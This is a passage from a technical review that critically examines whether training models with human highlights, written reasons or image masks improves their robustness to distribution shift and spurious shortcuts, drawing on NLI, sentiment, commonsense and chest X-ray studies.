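Another problem with the large MNLI gain in ER-Test is that the label-only BigBird model was weak. It scored 76.2 on SNLI, the dataset it was trained on, while an ordinary BERT model trained on the full dataset gets about 90% right. The BigBird model probably saw far fewer examples or trained badly. Adding highlights also raised its SNLI score by up to 2.9 points, and we'd expect gains on both familiar and new data if highlights were making up for a shortage of labelled examples.

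Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used a much stronger baseline. They trained BERT on 550,152 sentence pairs and averaged their main results over 25 seeds. Their explanations combined highlights with written reasons. To use a written reason, they marked the input words that appeared in it, ignoring common words such as "a" and "is". For example, the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" contradicts the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The annotator's reason was that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, so they marked "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

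BERT places a marker at the start of the input and bases its answer on the marker's final representation. In each layer, 12 attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights, determine what goes into that representation. Stacey and colleagues kept the total loss given above but used a different explanation loss, which compares the attention in the last layer with a target:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(d_t-a_{t,h})^2$$

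Here a_{t,h} is the attention from head h to word t, and H is the number of supervised heads. The target d_t divides attention equally among the marked words, so if three words are marked, each has a target of one third. Supervising three heads worked better than supervising all 12, perhaps because the other heads could still serve different functions.

| Test | Labels only | With explanations | Change |
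|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MNLI, genres in its training set | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI, other genres | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a model got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to be difficult for models, often with several sentences in the premise. The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI remained significant after a correction for testing on seven datasets. The gain on HANS did not, and accuracy on ANLI fell slightly.

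This is the best evidence that highlights help in natural language inference, but the effect is small. The accuracy gap between SNLI and the first MNLI test was 17.5 points without explanations and 17.0 with them. Accuracy also rose on SNLI, the familiar data, by nearly half as much as on MNLI.

The content of the explanations seems to matter here. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target attention among the words of each sentence, accuracy fell below the baseline on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI. Supervision may have improved accuracy because the baseline attended too little to the premise. The premise and the separator after it received 23% of the marker's attention in the baseline, and 51% when all 12 heads were supervised. A model that attends to both sentences should depend less on clues to the label in SNLI's hypotheses, which would fit the larger gain on SNLI-hard.

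Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, found no such gain with a different design. In their system, an extractor selects the most important words and a task model predicts the label. The extractor learns to match human highlights. Other losses encourage the selected words to be sufficient for the prediction, and the prediction to get worse without them. Selecting words is normally an all-or-nothing choice that training can't adjust gradually, so they used an approximate gradient to train both parts together.

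With explanation regularisation, the system's accuracy fell from 90.47% to 90.33% on SNLI, from 74.65% to 74.10% on MNLI and from 67.09% to 66.06% on HANS. It also fell by about half a percentage point on edited MNLI pairs where the correct label had changed. Accuracy rose from 76% to 78% on MNLI pairs that the researchers had highlighted themselves, but with only 50 pairs, that is a gain of one correct answer.

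The extractor did learn to select the words people mark. On the 50 MNLI pairs, its agreement with human highlights rose from 0.20 to 0.62 (on a 0 to 1 scale), even though it was trained only on SNLI. So a system can become much better at selecting those words in unfamiliar text without becoming more accurate. The extra losses make it harder to isolate the effect of the highlights, but these results don't support a large benefit.

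| Study | Seeds | MNLI, labels only | MNLI, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, best of 18 variants (macro F1) | 3 | 46.15 | 55.26 |
| Stacey and colleagues (accuracy) | 25 | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (accuracy) | not given | 74.65 | 74.10 |

All three studies trained models on SNLI and tested them on MNLI. The study with the large gain had the weakest baseline, and even its best model with highlights scored far below the other studies' models without highlights. This fits the theory that highlights mainly reduce the amount of labelled data needed, although the studies also differ in their models and methods.

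### Word lists and partial highlighting

If highlights help by showing a model which words express sentiment, a dictionary might help in the same way. Joshi and colleagues tried replacing highlights with a word list of 170,000 entries, which matched at least one word in 93% of their training reviews. With input times gradient and mean absolute error, the word list gave an accuracy of 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, compared with 92.0%, 94.6% and 95.5% for highlights.

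On these figures, the word list is the better option because it doesn't require annotating individual reviews. It was less useful on the template tests, where only one word-list variant had a lower average failure rate than the baseline. Because the baseline is so uncertain, we can't tell from the similar scores on new reviews whether both kinds of explanation help or neither does.

A word list can also mark what a model should ignore. Hate speech classifiers often react to words that merely name a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", so Joshi and colleagues penalised their models for relying on such words. They trained on posts from a white supremacist forum and tested on posts from the social network Gab. Four of the five variants of this penalty lowered accuracy on Gab, but the order variant raised it from 89.4% to 92.8%. On tweets, the best variant gained 1.2 points, which was not significant.

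In ER-Test, accuracy on the long film reviews unexpectedly fell and then rose as more of the training reviews had highlights. It was 92.4% when a random 5% had them, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. Part of the reason may be that highlighted reviews made up at least a third of every training batch, so the model saw the same few very often when only 5% had highlights. But accuracy varied by several points between runs, so chance could also produce this pattern. In the experiments of Zaidan and colleagues, the benefit grew much more smoothly.

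Choosing which reviews to highlight seemed to help, and the best method was to choose those where no word stood out in the label-only model's attributions. Highlighting 5% of reviews (about 350) this way gave 96.5% accuracy on the long film reviews, slightly more than highlighting 100% of reviews. This method had no clear advantage on the template tests.

### Highlights or more labels?

Annotators could use the time they spend highlighting to label more examples. When Zaidan and colleagues timed four people, three took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. Highlighting added relatively little work for the first three because they already had to look for evidence to choose a label.

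If highlighting doubles the time, labelling and highlighting 800 reviews takes as long as only labelling 1,600. The highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy and the larger set gave 88.5%. The difference is less than two of the 200 test reviews, so both were about equally good uses of the time. For the annotator who took 4.5 times as long, labelling more reviews without highlights would have been the better use of time.

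Joshi and colleagues made the comparison on unfamiliar data. They started with 1,000 labelled short film reviews and estimated what annotators could add in a given time. Based on a trial with 178 crowd workers, they assumed that labelling a review takes 141 seconds, highlighting one already labelled takes 110, and doing both takes 263. The table shows consistency on the IMDb contrast sets, which was 71.8% without extra annotation.

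| Extra time | New reviews with labels | Highlights on existing reviews | New reviews with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 68.7% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

They conclude that highlights are better when time is short, and that labels, or labels and highlights together, are better when there is more time. They estimate that 30 minutes of highlighting improves accuracy on the unseen review datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But 30 minutes is only enough time to highlight 16 reviews out of 1,000, and it's hard to see how so few could help as much as 615 new labelled ones. Most of the differences in the table are also smaller than the spread between runs, which reaches 17 points in one case.

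The 48-hour comparison is not a fair test of highlights. That would be enough time to highlight 1,556 reviews, but only 1,000 were available, and the highlighting results for 48 hours are identical to those for 24. We can conclude that two days of labelling helped, but not that two days of highlighting would have helped less.

The assumed times are doubtful too. The crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a short review, while the four annotators timed by Zaidan and colleagues averaged between 28 and 104 seconds for a full-length one. The crowd workers may have spent some of that time on other things. All four annotators also took longer to highlight a review with a known label than to label a new one, the opposite of what Joshi and colleagues assumed. If highlighting is the slower task, their comparison overstates the benefit of highlights per hour of work.

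Highlights make most sense when new examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, because annotators can add highlights to existing data. When unlabelled examples are plentiful, neither study gives a strong reason to collect highlights instead of more labels.

### Larger models

All of these results come from models that are small by today's standards. BERT has 109 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while many current language models have billions. Stacey and colleagues also tried DeBERTa, a stronger model with about 400 million parameters. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%, a quarter of BERT's gain, though it also had less room to improve.

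More recent work has not settled whether attention matching helps larger models. In late 2025, Kamp and colleagues tested it on four models of 110 to 160 million parameters, and whether it helped depended on the task and the model. There seem to be no published tests of human highlights on the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

Highlights may help those models less, because they have already learned from far more text which words express an opinion, so marking "dull" adds little. A highlight could still help when the training data contains a strong shortcut, because a model that has learned what "dull" means can still learn that "horror" predicts the label.

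## Does training a model to write out reasons help it on new data?

A model that generates text can learn to write a reason along with its answer, instead of learning to match highlights. Researchers call this self-rationalisation. The training target is the label plus the reason a person gave for it.

The e-SNLI dataset includes written reasons as well as highlights for SNLI's sentence pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A couple play in the tide with their young son" and the hypothesis is "The family is sitting down for dinner". The label is contradiction, and the annotator's reason is that the family cannot be doing both at once. A label-only model learns to output just the word "contradiction", while a self-rationalising model learns to output that word and the reason, in one order or the other.

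### Label first or reason first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The order of the label and the reason therefore determines which of them can influence the other. If x is the input, y the label and r the reason, the probability of the whole output splits in two different ways:

$$\text{label first: } p(y|x)\,p(r|x,y) \qquad\qquad \text{reason first: } p(r|x)\,p(y|x,r)$$

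When the model writes the label before the reason, the reason can't affect that label. The reason can only help through training, where learning to write it changes parameters that the model also uses to choose labels.

When the model writes its reason first, that reason becomes part of the input for its answer, and can lead it to the right label or, if mistaken, to the wrong one. The model can still rely on shortcuts, because it may use one to decide which reason to write. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" often appears with the label "contradiction". In an invented pair, the premise describes a cat curled up with its eyes closed, and the hypothesis is "The cat is sleeping". A model that relies on the word could begin its reason with "A cat cannot", and would then almost certainly answer "contradiction".

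Both orders share another problem, which is that reasons are much longer than labels. Training usually averages the loss over all the tokens in the output. For a label of T_y tokens and a reason of T_r tokens, where ℓ is the loss on a single token, the joint loss is:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{T_y+T_r}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\ell^{\,y}_t+\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\ell^{\,r}_t\right)$$

The annotator's version of the reason about the family has 14 words. If each word is one token, the label is only one of the 15 terms in the average. The model can then reduce its loss a good deal by getting better at writing e-SNLI-style sentences, even if it gets no better at choosing labels.

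### Small gains with little data, losses with more

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained over 700 models to test whether learning to write out reasons makes models rely less on shortcuts. They used two sizes each of GPT-2, BART and T5, three families of text-generating models, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI pairs and used five seeds for each setting.

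They put the label first because models had been more accurate with this order in earlier work. They also gave the self-rationalising models a second copy of each training pair, with its label but no reason. Models without these copies did worse in early trials, perhaps because they learned too much about writing reasons and too little about labels.

Two of the tests were out-of-distribution: HANS, and a set of inference pairs that people had edited to change the label. The other two were hard subsets of SNLI's test data. One was SNLI-hard. To build the other, Ross and colleagues found 3,496 features that correlate with a label in the training data, such as "sleeping" with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. They then selected 333 test pairs in which these features point to the wrong label.

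The table shows accuracy for four of the models after training on 1,000 pairs with labels only. The change from adding reasons is in brackets.

| Model | SNLI (familiar) | Edited pairs | HANS | SNLI-hard | Misleading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 66.39 (+1.12) | 48.84 (+0.80) | 52.66 (+1.42) | 48.70 (+0.59) | 47.59 (+3.61) |
| BART-base | 75.37 (+0.21) | 57.85 (+1.04) | 51.30 (+0.96) | 59.80 (−0.18) | 56.86 (+1.41) |
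| BART-large | 84.62 (+1.05) | 71.20 (+1.75) | 50.18 (+0.44) | 73.68 (+1.56) | 73.82 (+2.04) |
| T5-large | 84.03 (+0.26) | 71.08 (+0.62) | 51.54 (−1.13) | 74.26 (−0.10) | 75.45 (−0.42) |

BART-large improved on every test, and each gain was more than twice its standard error. But the gains were small, and the gain on familiar pairs was more than half as large as the gain on edited pairs. T5-large gained almost nothing and got worse on HANS. The HANS scores are hard to interpret because they are all close to the 50% a model would get by always answering "entailment".

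With larger training sets, the benefit shrank and often became a loss. Accuracy fell on both hard subsets for the GPT-2 and BART models except BART-large, and BART-base also got worse on HANS. Training with reasons lowered both T5 models' HANS scores at every training size. With 5,000 or more training pairs, it did narrow the gap between T5-large's accuracy on easy and hard test pairs. But only 76 test pairs were easy, so one answer changes the accuracy on them by 1.3 points.

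The fading benefit fits the theory that explanations mainly reduce the need for labelled data. That theory doesn't account for the losses, and Ross and colleagues did not establish their cause. Learning to write reasons may compete with learning to predict labels, because once a model has enough labels to learn the task, practice at writing reasons adds little and takes up some of the model's capacity.

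Larger models usually gained more from reasons, or lost less, than smaller models of the same family. The difference between BART-large and T5-large suggests that size does not predict the effect across families. Over all settings, the effect of reasons on the edited pairs correlated at only 0.27 with their effect on HANS, so a study using one test could easily reach a different conclusion from a study using the other.

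### Reasons for the right answer and against the wrong ones

Ross and colleagues ran the same comparison on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. One asks where you would get a dog if you don't have one, and offers a pet store, outside, a neighbour's house, a park and a rug. The results were less consistent than for inference. The larger GPT-2 and BART models generally improved, while the smaller ones and both T5 models tended to lose robustness when trained on all 7,598 questions. Most of the gains on hard questions were no bigger than their standard errors. In these questions, 43 features correlate with the answer, far fewer than in SNLI, so there were fewer shortcuts for the reasons to correct.

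Some of the written reasons in this dataset explain why the right answer is right, for example that pet shops sell dogs. Others explain why each wrong answer is wrong, and a third kind does both in one paragraph. The table shows how training on 1,000 questions with each kind changed accuracy on the ordinary test.

| Reasons | GPT-2 medium | BART-base | BART-large | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
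| For the right answer | +2.3 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Against the wrong answers | +0.9 | −3.5 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| Both | +2.6 | −1.4 | −2.3 | +1.0 |

All four models did worse with reasons against the wrong answers than with reasons for the right one. Ross and colleagues suggest that reasons help more when they are closely related to the right answer. Length is another possible cause. Reasons against the wrong answers average 60 tokens, compared with 29 for reasons for the right one, so the label makes up a smaller share of the loss. Ross and colleagues tried to rule this out by cutting the longer reasons off at 96 tokens, which did not improve the results. But that limit is well above the average length, so it probably left most of the reasons unchanged. Content did matter in the inference task, where shuffling the reasons among training pairs lowered all four models' accuracy on familiar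 data.

### Planted shortcuts

Gains were much larger in an experiment with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) trained it to write the reason first and then the label. They created the shortcut by choosing which examples to train on. For instance, to make long posts a sign of offensiveness, they selected 500 offensive posts longer than the median and 500 inoffensive posts shorter than it. They drew the 500 test posts from the original data without selecting for length.

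They did this for four tasks and four main shortcuts: long inputs, a present-tense first verb, a plural first noun, and membership in a program-generated cluster of similar texts. The table compares accuracy with and without a planted shortcut in the training data. The last two columns are averages over the shortcuts.

| Task | No shortcut: labels only | No shortcut: with reasons | Planted shortcut: labels only | Planted shortcut: with reasons |
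|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Is this claim true? | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Does the premise imply the hypothesis? (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Is this post offensive? | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

On e-SNLI, a planted shortcut lowered the label-only model's score by about 20 points and that of the model trained to write reasons by about 5. Training with reasons also reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and the shortcut from 0.49 to 0.18, so the model seemed to rely on the shortcut less. On claim checking, training with reasons improved the score by 10 points. On the first task, it made almost no difference, and the label-only model had barely picked up the shortcut there.

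For offensive posts, Ludan and colleagues overstate the benefit of reasons by emphasising how much they reduce the accuracy lost to a shortcut. The loss shrinks by 6.5 points, but 4 of those points arise because the model with reasons was less accurate to begin with, so its final accuracy is only 2.5 points higher.

A planted shortcut differs from a natural distribution shift in ways that make training on reasons more likely to help. The shortcut matches the label in every training example, so the labels contain no evidence against it. Natural data nearly always includes some counterexamples, as MNLI does for the word-overlap rule. The annotators also didn't know about the shortcut when they wrote their reasons, so a reason is unlikely to mention the length of a post or the tense of its first verb. The test examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, so their topics and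 style hardly change. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether reasons stop a model from relying on a strong shortcut, but it doesn't show how the model would do on text from another source.

Ludan and colleagues also varied the strength of one shortcut on e-SNLI. Training the model to write out reasons gave an advantage only when the shortcut's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. If both labels and both values of the shortcut are equally common, a correlation of 0.8 means that the shortcut predicts the correct label in 90% of the training examples. Many natural shortcuts are weaker than this or apply to only a few examples, and Ludan and colleagues did not test a mixture of several weak ones.

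When the planted shortcut was the length of a post, training a model to write out reasons raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.4%, where guessing would give 50%. This may be because some reasons in this dataset just restate the label. The reason for an inoffensive post can be "this post does not imply anything offensive". A model can use the length of the post to choose between writing this sentence and describing an insult, and the label then follows from whichever it wrote.

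Some of the gains may also be unstable. In the main e-SNLI results, the label-only model scored 76.0% with the present-tense shortcut, and training it to write reasons added 10.6 points. A later table in the same paper lists a label-only score of 85.8% for what appears to be the same setting, with a gain of 2.2 points from reasons. If the second score comes from a new training run, chance has a large effect on these results. The average gain on e-SNLI is still too large and too consistent across shortcuts for chance to explain all of it.

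Smaller models benefited less. Averaged over tasks and shortcuts, reasons raised accuracy by 6.9 points for the largest version of GPT-3 and by 1.8 for the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Without a planted shortcut, reasons lowered accuracy by 13.2 points for the smallest version and by 1.8 for the largest. A small model probably writes worse reasons, and when the reason comes first, the model has to base its answer on it. For the small versions of BART and T5, reasons weakened the link between predictions and the shortcut but did not raise accuracy.

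These results are easier to reconcile with those of Ross and colleagues than they look from the headline numbers. Both studies found that reasons could help with 1,000 training examples, and that larger models usually gained more. The much bigger gains with GPT-3 could come from its size, the strength of the planted shortcuts or the order of the output. The two studies differ in all three, so we can't separate their effects. Ludan and colleagues did not test whether the advantage remains with 100,000 examples. It might last longer than it did for SNLI's natural shortcuts, because more examples would not expose a shortcut that is always right in training.

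### Keeping long reasons from crowding out the label

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, October 2025) directly compares the two orders. The team collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 tasks, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and stance detection. Tencent's language model Hunyuan-turbo wrote the 252,507 reasons after seeing the correct labels, so they are not human explanations in the usual sense. The team then used rules to filter out faulty reasons, and people revised some of the text.

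Shi and colleagues trained versions of Qwen1.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, in several ways. One of these, which they call Align, addresses the difference in length between labels and reasons. The model practises giving the label and writing the reason as separate outputs, and each has its own average loss:

$$L_{\text{Align}} = \frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\ell^{\,y}_t+\frac{1}{T_r}\sum_{t=1}^{T_r}\ell^{\,r}_t$$

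The label now counts as much as the whole reason, however long the reason is. At test time, the model gives only the label.

The table shows average accuracy on five tasks when models were tested on the task they trained on, so the data was familiar. The columns give the number of parameters, and the scores are averages over three seeds.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
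| Labels only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Label, then reason | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Reason, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Separate losses (Align) | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Models trained with either ordinary form of self-rationalisation did worse than those trained on labels alone at every size, and putting the reason first did worst. Models trained with separate losses for the label and the reason did better than those trained on labels alone, although the gain was under half a point for the two larger models. This suggests that the poorer results in earlier experiments may come partly from how researchers combined labels and reasons, and that the reasons may still be useful.

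To find out why writing a reason first hurts, Shi and colleagues examined 400 cases where a 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer directly but the wrong one after reasoning. Most of the errors came from misunderstanding part of the text, and few from faulty logic. These tasks often depend on one or two key phrases, so a model that comments on the entire text has more chances to misread something and carry the mistake into its answer.

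To test the models on unfamiliar data, Shi and colleagues held out one whole task at a time and trained on all the others, either with labels only or with Align. A new task is a bigger change than a new dataset for the same task.

| Unseen task | 0.5 billion: labels only | 0.5 billion: Align | 7 billion: labels only | 7 billion: Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 | 39.4 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
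| Stance detection | 44.5 | 51.0 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 | 41.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 43.6 | 44.2 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Training models to write out reasons improved every score. The average gain was 8.1 points for the smallest model, 4.2 for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and 1.1 for the largest model trained. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gains of less than a point at 7 billion parameters could be chance.

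Shi and colleagues point out that their 7-billion-parameter model matches a 72-billion-parameter model on some unseen tasks. Most of this is due to the rest of its training, because the version trained only on labels, without written reasons, already beat the larger model in reading comprehension, 80.8 to 80.0. The larger model had received none of this extra training.

Here the smallest models gained most, whereas in the English experiments the larger models usually gained most. One possible reason is that Align lets a small model learn from reasons without writing one before it answers. Small models also had much more room to improve. If the gain keeps shrinking as models grow, it may be negligible for the largest models of 2026, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on them.

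### Transfer to 19 other datasets

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of self-rationalising models on new data. They trained 402 versions of T5-Large and 302 of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Most versions learned from 128 or fewer examples per class. The training examples came from either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence whose reasons were written by GPT-3. In both cases the label came before the reason.

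Yang and colleagues then tested the models on 19 other datasets. Nine were for natural language inference and six for fact-checking, with topics such as climate change and COVID-19. In the remaining four, the models judged whether a machine-written summary was true to the original article. All 19 resemble inference because the model has to decide whether one text supports another. The table gives macro F1 for two OLMo models trained on 128 examples per class.

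| Training data | Same dataset | The other training dataset | Nine outside datasets with three labels | All 19 outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| e-FEVER | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The model trained on e-SNLI scored much higher on its own dataset than the model trained on e-FEVER did on its own, but it did worse on the other datasets. The e-FEVER model also did almost as well on e-SNLI as the e-SNLI model. A high score on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to which training set will transfer well. e-FEVER's inputs are about three times as long as e-SNLI's, and its claims probably have more in common with most of the outside datasets.

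Yang and colleagues measured how well self-rationalising models transfer, but their results don't show whether the reasons help, because all of their models learned to write reasons and there was no label-only baseline. The same models trained only on labels might have scored higher or lower. The e-FEVER model might transfer better because of its claims, its evidence, its reasons or some combination of these.

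Yang and colleagues found that models with more accurate labels also tended to write reasons that scored higher on an automatic measure of quality. But the measure scores each reason as a justification of the correct label, so a model that chooses the wrong label and justifies it will usually get a low score for its reason too. We therefore can't conclude from this correlation that better reasons led to better answers.

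In some cases, the reason had little to do with the label. For example, the claim that Guns N' Roses is an American hard rock band was stated directly in the evidence. An OLMo model trained on all of e-SNLI correctly labelled the claim as supported, but its reason was "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard". The model writes the label before the reason, so the reason cannot change the label.

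### Explanations in the prompt

Explanations can also be added to worked examples in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the results aren't direct evidence about training. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five language models eight examples each and tested them mostly on inputs designed to mislead. Adding human reasons to the examples raised average accuracy by 3 to 4 points for two models and lowered it for the other three. Reasons that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few human ones raised it for all five, by 3.3 to 7.3 points. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, had GPT-4o write a reason for every possible label, so that the model being tested would weigh the alternatives before choosing. For each of five models, this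 method beat both examples without reasons and examples with a single reason on at least six of eight shifted datasets. When GPT-4o was tested, its accuracy rose from 65.2% to 70.9% on a difficult set of paraphrase questions but fell from 83.7% to 78.9% on ordinary ones.

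## Does showing an image model where to look help it in new settings?

An image classifier usually outputs only a label, so it can't learn to write out reasons as a language model can. Instead, people mark the relevant regions of each image, and training penalises the model for using the rest, much as explanation regularisation penalises a text model for using unmarked words.

### Planted shortcuts

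The best-known version of this penalty comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. The penalty applies to the gradient for each pixel. Let A_nd be 1 if pixel d of image n is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ_nk be the probability the model gives to class k. The loss is then:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

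The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises sensitivity to the irrelevant pixels, and the third keeps the model's parameters θ small. The loss doesn't reward large gradients on the relevant pixels, because a model that makes a confident prediction can have small gradients even there.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 a square of shade 80. In the test images, the shades were random. A small network scored 96% on ordinary test digits. When they trained it on the images with squares, it scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned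 to the level for ordinary digits.

This is close to the most favourable case for a penalty. The researchers created the shortcut, so they could mark its exact location in every training image. The square is separate from the digit, and the digit alone is enough to answer correctly. The square's shade is also useless in the test images, so a model loses nothing there by ignoring it.

The experiment raised the practical problem of how strong to make the penalty. Developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, a model that uses the shortcut will score highest. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez recommend increasing the penalty's weight, λ₁, until the first two terms of the loss function are about the same size. Setting λ₁ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but setting it far higher reduced the model to guessing.

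Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, tried a planted shortcut in photographs, with far fewer marks. In their training images, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land, while the test images mixed the two. They used boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images. Their preferred loss, called Energy, rewards the model for increasing the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If M_p is 1 for pixels in the box and 0 elsewhere, and A⁺_p is the positive attribution of pixel p, that share is:

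$$\frac{\sum_p M_p A^+_p}{\sum_p A^+_p}$$

An older alternative, the L1 loss, rewards the model for spreading its attributions evenly over the whole box, including any background in the corners.

Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the model had to classify the background. The bird was now the shortcut, and the marked region was the area outside the box. The table gives average accuracy over four runs.

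| Training | Classify the bird: waterbirds on land | Classify the bird: all images | Classify the background: waterbirds on land | Classify the background: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Boxes, L1 loss | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| Boxes, Energy loss | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |

Accuracy rose in both versions of the task, so the boxes seem to steer the model towards whichever region the researchers choose. But the model still relied heavily on the shortcut, as its accuracy on waterbirds over land was only 56.1%, slightly better than chance.

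When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50% on ordinary photographs, the Energy loss still concentrated attributions on the objects almost as well as before. They didn't test whether loose boxes still protect against a shortcut. On these photographs, where training and test data were alike, better-placed attributions usually came with some loss of accuracy, because the background was still useful evidence.

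### X-rays from another hospital or angle

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several methods on real differences between medical images. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. Of the patients with the condition, 90% came from PadChest in the training data and 90% came from NIH in the test data. A model that only recognised the collection would be right 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing. The mask for this task was the same circle for every image, and it left out the edges because earlier models seemed to use the patient's shoulders.

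The other task was to detect pneumonia, with boxes around the signs of the disease. The shift was in the direction of the X-ray, front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the patients with the disease had one view in training and the opposite view in testing. Viviano and colleagues also built a version of each task without the misleading correlation.

They compared five ways of using the masks. Two of them penalise gradients outside the mask: the method of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, and GradMask, which uses the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The other three use a second copy of each image in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the two copies:

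$$\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\rVert_2$$

The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the two representations apart, and trains the classifier to produce representations that this network can't distinguish. The simplest method, Masked, trains the classifier only on shuffled copies and tests it on complete images.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. "Overlap" is the area shared by the mask and the pixels with the highest attributions, divided by the total area they cover together. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

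| Method | Heart: shift | Heart: no shift | Heart: overlap under shift | Pneumonia: shift | Pneumonia: no shift | Pneumonia: overlap under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
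| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Masks could help a great deal when the shift was severe. On the pneumonia task, the label-only model had an AUC of 0.20, far below chance, which means it was ranking patients largely by the direction of the X-ray. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68. The gains were much smaller on the heart task, where GradMask's gain of 0.04 was only about two standard errors.

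Without a shift between the training and test data, masks rarely helped and sometimes made the model much worse. ActDiff lowered the AUC on the heart task from 0.93 to 0.63. A hospital would need good reason to expect a shift before using ActDiff.

Models with better-placed attributions did not reliably generalise better. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the best AUC but the worst overlap, while GradMask had one of the best overlaps but did no better than chance. On the heart task, the Masked models had the highest AUC but much lower overlap than ActDiff. Viviano and colleagues found a strong relationship between overlap and generalisation in an artificial dataset where the shortcut was a small box in a corner, as in the digit experiment, but the relationship disappeared in the X-rays.

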